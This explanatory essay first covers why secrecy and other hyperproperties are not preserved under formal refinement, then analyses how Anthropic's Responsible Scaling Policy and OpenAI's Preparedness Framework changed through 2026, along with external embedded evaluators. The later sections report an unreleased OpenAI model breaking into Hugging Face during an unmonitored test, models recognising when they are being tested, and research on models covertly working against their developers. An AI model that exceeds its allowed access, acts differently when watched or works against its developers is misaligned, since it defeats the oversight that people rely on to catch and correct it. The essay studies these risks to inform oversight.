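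Clarkson and Schneider call a complete run a trace. Let T be the set of traces a system can produce. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. If T′ refines T, it contains only traces from T, so

T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P,

and the refined system satisfies P too. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is itself a set of traces. The system satisfies it if T ∈ H, and this tells us nothing about a smaller set T′.

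For each value of the secret bit h, a refinement can allow output 0, output 1 or both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible systems. All nine are correct refinements, but only the three that allow the same outputs for both values of h keep the secret. The other six reveal h at least some of the time.

### Which hyperproperties survive

A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a system satisfies it, so does every system obtained by removing traces from that one. Refinement always preserves such hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider show that they include all safety hyperproperties, which are those whose violations can always be demonstrated with a finite set of partial traces.

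One of these is observational determinism, which requires any two runs that start out the same to a public observer to keep looking the same. A violation is a pair of runs that start out the same and later look different, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. Refinement can break generalised noninterference, though. For any two runs, this property requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and a refinement can remove that third run.

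A team could therefore replace secrecy with observational determinism and refine freely from then on. But observational determinism also forbids the harmless coin toss, because the result varies from run to run. Of the nine systems above, only "always 0" and "always 1" satisfy it.

Average response time has the same problem as secrecy. Suppose a request can take 0.2 or 1.6 seconds, and the average over all possible runs must not exceed 1 second. The specification meets this limit because the two runs average 0.9 seconds. A program that always takes 1.6 seconds refines the specification but breaks the limit. A rule that no response may take longer than 2 seconds would still hold after refinement.

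The problem is older than the word "hyperproperty". Mantel's *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001) cites Jeremy Jacob's 1989 discussion of it and John McLean's 1994 explanation that these secrecy properties are conditions on sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean as the first to treat security policies formally in this way.

Researchers often call this problem the refinement paradox. McIver and Morgan reply that it is not a paradox, because each notion of refinement preserves only some properties, and the traditional one preserves neither secrecy nor speed. A refinement can therefore be correct without preserving everything we care about.

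### Refinement that preserves ignorance

One remedy is to change the definition of refinement. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) tracks the set of values the secret could still have, given everything an observer has seen, and calls this set the shadow. In addition to the usual conditions, a refinement must not leave the observer with a smaller shadow than the specification could have. After a coin toss the shadow is {0, 1}, but after the program prints h it contains only h, so the program is not a refinement under Morgan's definition.

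This definition has a cost, because it works only if engineers assume a more powerful observer. Suppose a program copies the secret into a public variable v and then sets v to 0. This looks safe if observers see v only at the end. But suppose the next instruction is "set v to any value":

1. Setting v to 0 is pointless if the next instruction changes it anyway, so a programmer deletes that step.
2. "Set v to any value" allows the programmer to leave v alone.
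3. Now v still contains the secret.

Both changes are routine, and neither involves the secret directly. To allow such changes, Morgan has to treat the secret as revealed from the moment it enters v. For similar reasons, he assumes that the observer can see which branch of the program runs. His method therefore rejects some programs that would be safe against a weaker observer. He accepts this because otherwise a programmer on a large project would have to search the entire program for secrets before making a small local change.

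Mantel keeps the ordinary definition of refinement but repairs each proposed step. In his example, two public events and one secret event can occur in any order. For instance, a company may publish announcements A and B and hold a secret meeting. A designer then adds the rule that B can come only after A or the meeting, so anyone who sees B without an earlier A knows that the meeting took place. Mantel's operators prevent this by removing additional behaviours or by keeping some that the designer wanted to remove.

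Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen object in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement* that designers may find these corrections hard to predict and the resulting system hard to build. They prefer to let developers design the system and then prove that it reveals no more than the specification permits.

Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes a more general solution called pop-refinement. A specification is a statement about whole programs, and each refinement narrows the set of acceptable programs. If the first specification requires secrecy, every later specification must imply secrecy too. This is the same implication test used for decompositions, with secrecy written into the parent requirement. Pop-refinement doesn't help if the author forgot to mention secrecy, and the project describes only simple examples so far.

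### Two meanings of "may"

"The system may output 0 or 1" can mean either that the programmer is free to pick one of the two values or that the system must choose unpredictably each time it runs. Heisel and colleagues credit Jan Jürjens with separating these two meanings, which earlier formal work had blurred. A refinement may remove the programmer's freedom but must preserve the unpredictability that protects a secret.

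To protect the secret bit h, the author could require the output to be a fair coin toss independent of h. This rules out printing h, but it also rules out the safe program that always outputs 0, and it means the system needs a source of randomness.

A program can also leak h through the probabilities of its runs. Suppose it outputs h 90 percent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. All four runs in the table remain possible, so checking only which runs are possible does not reveal the leak. But if both values of h are equally likely beforehand, a single output gives the observer about 0.53 bits of information about h. This is why Heisel and colleagues include probabilities in their definition.

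Lau and colleagues found a way to leave the implementer more freedom. Their specification requires choices that outsiders can observe to follow a rule, called a driver, that depends only on public information. The designer can choose almost any such rule. In the example of the secret bit, "always 0" would pass, but "output h" would fail because it uses the secret.

One example is a circuit that multiplies two numbers, finishing in one cycle if either number is zero and taking longer otherwise. The specification allows the timing to reveal whether either number is zero, but nothing else about them. Engineers can still make the circuit faster or slower, as long as its timing depends only on whether either number is zero.

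With this method, Lau and colleagues proved that the timing of a processor with branch prediction and interrupts reveals only what its specification permits. They also connected the proof to an encryption program, Salsa20, so that the guarantee covers hardware and software together. The processor has a minimal instruction set and runs one thread. The proof covers timing measured in clock cycles but not power consumption.

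Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, take the stricter approach used for the operating-system kernels seL4 and CertiKOS, which bans choices from the specification if an observer could tell the results apart. This excludes a program that prints random bits, even though it reveals no secrets. They argue that the ban has not been much of an obstacle in practice, citing the kernels verified under it. That is reasonable evidence for kernels, but weaker evidence for systems that need visible randomness, such as those that publish freshly encrypted messages.

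Their main case study is ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs separate. Suppose program A may send messages to program B, but B must not send anything back. In the original standard, A gets an error if B's message queue is full. B can therefore signal to A by either reading its messages or leaving the queue full. An ordinary refinement proof can miss this leak because it may compare only the messages in the queue and ignore the errors.

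Sun and colleagues closed this channel by silently discarding messages when the queue is full, and proved the revised design secure. But A no longer finds out when a message fails to reach B, which could be a safety problem if the message was a warning. The security proof cannot show whether restoring secrecy justifies weakening this other guarantee.

The proof itself took four weeks. Only 48 lines dealt specifically with security, compared with 848 for the main refinement proof, so a team that already plans to prove refinement may not need much more work to prove secrecy as well.

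### Checking the finished system

A team can also refine in the usual way and check secrecy again afterwards. Mantel considers repeating the whole analysis after every step too much work, but he calls waiting until the end "a very poor approach". By then the team has made all its design decisions, and blocking the leaks may make the system useless.

The check often uses self-composition, which analyses two copies of the system side by side. Both copies get the same public inputs but different secrets, and their public outputs must match. For the program that prints h, one copy outputs 0 and the other 1, which reveals the leak.

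The coin toss fails this check too, because two tosses can differ. Clarkson and Schneider proved that comparing k copies works for any safety hyperproperty that k runs are enough to violate, but had no complete method for the rest. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (2021), Lamport and Schneider extended self-composition to a larger class, which includes the hyperproperties they had seen used for security, and applied it to high-level designs. Programmers still have to refine such a design into code, which can introduce a new leak.

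### When separate teams refine separate parts

Ordinary requirements can also fail after correct refinements if different teams refine different parts. Specifications in everyday language often leave cases open, and *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) notes that two implementations can both conform to the same text and still behave differently.

Suppose a car's cruise control has a radar that may report distances from 0 to 250 metres and a controller that must accept distances from 0 to 200 metres. The design works with the planned radar, which detects only up to 180 metres. Then the radar team installs a better model that reports up to 230 metres, and the controller team extends the controller's range to 210 metres. Both changes are correct refinements, because the radar stays within its permitted range and the controller accepts more than it must. But when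 the radar reports 220 metres, the requirements don't determine what the controller does. It might switch itself off or brake.

Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019), in *Correct-by-construction*, call two parts composable if the second must accept every value that the first may output. For them, refining a part means that it accepts at least the inputs it accepted before and produces no outputs that were previously unacceptable. If the original parts are composable, their refinements are too:

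new radar outputs ⊆ old radar outputs ⊆ old controller inputs ⊆ new controller inputs.

They also prove that composability is necessary if the teams are to work independently. If the radar may report 220 metres and the controller need not accept it, one team can build a radar that reports 220 metres and the other a controller that doesn't accept it. The teams might avoid this mismatch by luck, but their requirements do not guarantee that they will. Limiting the radar's reports to 200 metres or making the controller accept 250 would solve the problem.

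Ariane 5 had a similar mismatch. Its new trajectory produced a horizontal bias outside the range that the old number conversion could handle.

Composability alone is not enough, because a controller could accept every radar reading and never brake. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore require in *Functional requirements decomposition in set-based design* that the parts at each level are composable and that together they refine the requirement above them. They prove that if both conditions hold at every level, separate teams can work independently and the finished system will meet the top-level requirement.

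That proof concerns the ranges of inputs and outputs, so it does not cover secrecy. Suppose one part outputs a random bit r, and another outputs r if the secret is 0 and the opposite of r if the secret is 1. Each output on its own looks like a fair coin toss and reveals nothing about the secret. But anyone who sees both outputs can work out the secret, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

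Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann (2002), in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional - Sometimes*, found that a refinement that preserves confidentiality in one subsystem does not always preserve it in the larger system. Teams that split a secrecy requirement therefore also need someone to check what an observer can learn from all the parts together.

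## Anthropic's commitment to pause and the policy that replaced it

From September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had a policy of pausing work on more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it deliberately gave up that commitment and published its reasons. It replaced the commitment with a smaller set of promises, a list of recommendations for the whole industry and regular public reports on risk.

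### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment. A company whose safeguards are late can comply with the rest of the rule only by pausing.

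The first version had an exception in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

Version 2, from October 2024, set a much lower bar for the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A race between several companies will often include a competitor that meets this condition. As Williams and Freund point out, every commitment in the policy was therefore conditional in principle.

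### Smaller changes before the rewrite

Anthropic had also been loosening the details. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers every revision since 2023. In version 2.0, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped a required sixfold safety margin between current models and the next threshold, saying nobody could yet tell how large the margin should be. It also stopped listing specific safeguards for ASL-3, the level its models were approaching, and instead described the result they had to achieve. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time its models reached the level below.

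On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from taking the weights. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

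Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted help with weapons. It said they were more likely to get that help through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but a single thief could publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unrestricted model.

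The timing makes the change harder to judge. Outsiders would see the same revision whether Anthropic had analysed the threat better or had found that it could not meet the standard in time.

### Version 3.0 taken apart

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Some of its promises apply regardless of what competitors do. For models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters for dangerous requests, controls on who can get exemptions, and security measures. For models that could sabotage an AI company from within, it promises to publish reports on their capabilities, their tendencies and its monitoring. For models that could automate AI research, it promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of Claude's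 behaviour, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more flaws than outside bug hunters do.

Apart from the ASL-3 protections, these are mostly promises to do work or to report. Anthropic writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI once AI can automate research.

The demanding standards are now recommendations for the whole industry. For example, at the threshold for automated research, a developer should make a "strong argument" that using or stealing its model would not make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would require roughly level 4 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. That level is meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights.

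Other promises depend on competitors. The first two cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if it has to. If any competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment to do so.

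The remaining two elements are the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". Anthropic will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and assess the overall risk from Anthropic's public models and its more dangerous internal ones. Each must explain why the benefits justify the risk. If the explanation relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk.

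| | Old policy, up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Anthropic pauses if the required safeguards are not ready, unless the exception applies | No general commitment, only delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state attackers (about RAND level 4) | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the industry |
| Higher safety levels defined in advance | Two levels beyond current capabilities, the higher one only vaguely | Safeguards for the next capability level only |
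| Affirmative safety case | Required once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument" recommended to the industry, at a higher threshold |

Anthropic can keep the new promises without keeping the old one. Suppose a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, and Anthropic trains a model that can automate AI research without protecting it against theft by states. Anthropic does the security research it promised, gets the reviews and approvals it needs, and publishes a Risk Report in which it admits the danger and argues for going ahead. It has then kept every unconditional promise in version 3.0, but the old policy would have required it to pause or invoke the exception.

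Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It gave up an obligation to add stronger ones later, which matters more as models become more dangerous.

### The reversed starting level

The old policy depended on what competitors did, and so does much of the new one. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors have them or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

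In logic, "strong safeguards unless a competitor lacks them" and "strong safeguards if no competitor lacks them" can mean the same thing. The reversal might have changed very little if Anthropic always knew what its competitors were doing, but it often won't know.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | Match or exceed theirs |
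| At least one lacks them | May lower its own | Company promises only |
| Nobody else is close | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards while the lead lasts |
| It cannot tell | Strong safeguards | Company promises only |

The last row matters most because Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. Companies keep their security measures and unreleased models secret, so strong evidence about all of them will be rare.

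Anthropic used to need a reason to go below the strong safeguards, but now it has to adopt them only if someone has evidence that they are needed. The burden of proof shifted in the same way for Thiokol on the night before Challenger's launch.

### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is about collective action, since the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

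Whether the argument works depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other companies' AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic pauses, and a 9 percent chance if Anthropic continues, because its research and example reduce the risk. Pausing is safer if Anthropic's own models add 2 percentage points, which brings the total to 11 percent, but continuing is safer if they add half a point, which brings it to 9.5 percent.

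Anthropic's progress may also push its competitors to go faster, which would raise the 9 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate.

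Every developer that thinks of itself as relatively careful can make the same argument. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer a joint pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that some competitors would not prefer one. He expects them to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, so he does not think Anthropic could start a joint pause by going first.

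If he is right, the remedy is a law that binds everyone. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get such a law than its own logic required. It has done more since then. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

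### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models, because if it declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold, it had to adopt expensive safeguards or stop. NASA had a similar incentive with the Shuttle's booster joint, which needed no waiver as long as NASA classified it as having a backup seal.

Anthropic reduced the problem by removing most of the consequences of finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Its staff can now write in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous without committing the company to a pause. This makes it easier for them to be candid, but it also makes the finding less useful, since outsiders cared about the threshold mainly because crossing it would lead to action. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had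 crossed the threshold.

Anthropic still has some incentive to conclude that its models fall short of the threshold for automated research, because crossing it can trigger outside review and the two commitments to delay.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal, and that the policies' best use is to make a company work hard on ambitious but achievable targets. His example is resistance to jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons without the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

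Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the thresholds for the higher levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models against the best-resourced states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting them so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks an impossible target distorts a company's priorities and risk assessments, and that the effort is better spent on targets it can reach.

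He is persuasive about deadlines that no team could meet. But he also cites RAND's statement that a level of security is not currently possible, and that statement refers to level 5. The security requirement that became a recommendation corresponds to level 4.

His experience with ASL-3 is better evidence. Anthropic activated those protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So a company that must pause as soon as it cannot rule out danger may have to pause long before it can persuade anyone else to join. Supporters of the old rule could answer that it was meant to work this way, because waiting for compelling evidence may mean acting too late.

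### Three options

Williams and Freund describe three things Anthropic could have done:

1. keep the commitment and actually pause when the time came;
2. keep the commitment and invoke the exception when the time came;
3. drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer dropping the commitment to pause. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and relying on the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if the models added a lot. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and would rather it be honest about this than keep a commitment it would not follow.

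But dropping the commitment does not remove the temptation to play down the added risk. Anthropic can make the same argument in a Risk Report, although the board and the Trust must then approve it. Invoking the exception would also have had the advantage of attracting attention, because, as with a waiver, Anthropic would have been announcing an exception to its own safety rule. Williams and Freund themselves expect a Risk Report that admits unacceptable risk but justifies deployment to cause less of a reaction than a pause would have.

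Karnofsky opposed waiting to use the exception because the old rules were already affecting daily decisions, and staff needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. He does not think waiting would obviously have been wrong. His reasons are good ones to stop planning around level 5, but weaker ones for dropping the pause at every level.

### Was it a broken promise?

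Critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that some people chose careers partly on that understanding. They argue that if a company can rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, it has not committed itself to anything.

Anthropic's defenders can point to the footnote and to the company's statement that it would keep revising the policy. Karnofsky had written publicly about escape clauses from the start, but he regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct that impression.

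The charge is mostly fair. Anyone who read the footnote knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic removed the rule instead of invoking this exception, while saying that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had publicly described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and nobody could have learned from the footnote that it would withdraw that commitment before the situation arose.

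Anthropic disclosed the change in the introduction to version 3.0, which explains that the previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did, and that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry recommendations alone. The changelog gives detailed reasons for small revisions, but describes version 3.0 only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to another page for the changes.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4 and the moving research threshold

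Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, in April, it added that it might pause even when none of the competitor scenarios applied, which it was already free to do. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, but it has to show the unredacted report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

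The threshold for automated AI research changed most often. Until February 2026 there were two: a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, which it defined as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic refined the definition in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4. Its models now cross the threshold if either of these is true:

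- they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost;
- AI progress is at least twice as fast as before AI contributed significantly to research, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers each year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Fitting two years of such progress into one would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

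The second test measures the actual speed of progress, not how much of it AI contributes. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to a third of its old rate, and that AI research tools keep it steady. AI is then tripling the speed, but the models do not cross the threshold under this test. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well stay steady.

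The new threshold suits that purpose, but AI could do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering any requirement. A model would have crossed the old threshold much earlier, once it could do one junior researcher's job, and Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic admits that the new threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

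### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down in several ways. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents some of them as a single pause, but they were separate decisions:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse.
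- It had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

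Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this was possible.

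Instead he proposed five principles for a US law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would limit how quickly a much stronger model could help build the next one. Finally, the law would slow progress across the industry.

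For this last principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. He preferred "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is almost the same as the rule in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but it would bind every frontier developer.

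### How much of the old commitment returned

In November, Anthropic did much of what the old policy would have required. It judged that some safeguards were not good enough for more capable models, and held back releases and training while it improved those safeguards. It acted alone, without waiting for its competitors.

But it had no obligation to do so. Suppose in January Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its security and starts training anyway. That could have violated the old policy, but version 3.4 allows it unless one of the competitor scenarios applies. Anthropic would only have to explain its reasoning in a later Risk Report. Anthropic also decides what "satisfied" means and when the delay ends. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the new measures over time.

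The size of the slowdown is in dispute. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues during the delay. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that doesn't slow the technology much.

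Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, he estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland calls these numbers highly uncertain. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

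The delays are also a small test of the claim that slowing down alone would do a company too much damage. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. Investors may have had other reasons, and a six-week delay is very different from the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared. But Anthropic could evidently have kept a binding commitment to short delays.

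A law could restore the old commitment without the collective-action problem, at least within the United States. If government testers decided whether a threshold had been crossed, the law would also help with the incentive not to declare one crossed. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic's old rule exists only as a recommendation and a proposal.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also changed its rule before having to apply it. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated the risk of each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was Medium or lower, and had to stop developing it if safeguards could not bring the risk below Critical.

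In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework to rate a model's capabilities instead of its residual risk. A model with High capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needed them during development as well. OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would disclose the change publicly.

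In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached Critical capability for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused work on Astra and announced another rewrite of its safety rules. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was not monitoring because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI then made continuous automated monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 percent more computing.

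Later in 2026, OpenAI decided to release Astra at the Critical level with additional safeguards, as "Path to Astra" explains. This was not clearly a breach of the 2023 rule, because "Critical" had changed its meaning. The original framework allowed OpenAI to release a model with Critical capability if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to Medium. To compare the two decisions, outsiders need to know how much risk remains after Astra's safeguards, which the capability rating does not include.

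## Outside evaluators: from employee-like access to limited pilots

Outsiders can find out how much risk remains in a model like Astra only if the company tells them or lets someone in to look. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, which gave four organisations much less access.

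### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's written reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

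OpenAI had used similar terms before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to submit every publication for approval. Anything they discovered by using an unreleased model was confidential unless OpenAI agreed otherwise.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks such tests miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

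- Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.
- Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first two because it happened during an unmonitored test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Nobody could have caught it by testing the finished model.

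GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that evaluators with employee-like access can investigate risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. It recommends starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned the models are. It also says assessments should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

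### The September pledges

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step of the slowdown that Amodei called for that month. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as saying "employee-like access". Amodei later included embedded evaluators in his proposals for a US law.

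The parent requirement is therefore that independent evaluators can see roughly what an employee can see. This is vague because employees don't see everything. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to show most of its employees its unredacted Risk Reports. But most employees can talk to colleagues and read internal messages, and they can follow up on something odd without asking permission each time.

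On 22 September, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. The company's requests included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

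| Evaluator | Question | Length or extent | Models and records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misaligned behaviour during training? | A first phase on one training run | Samples of checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run |
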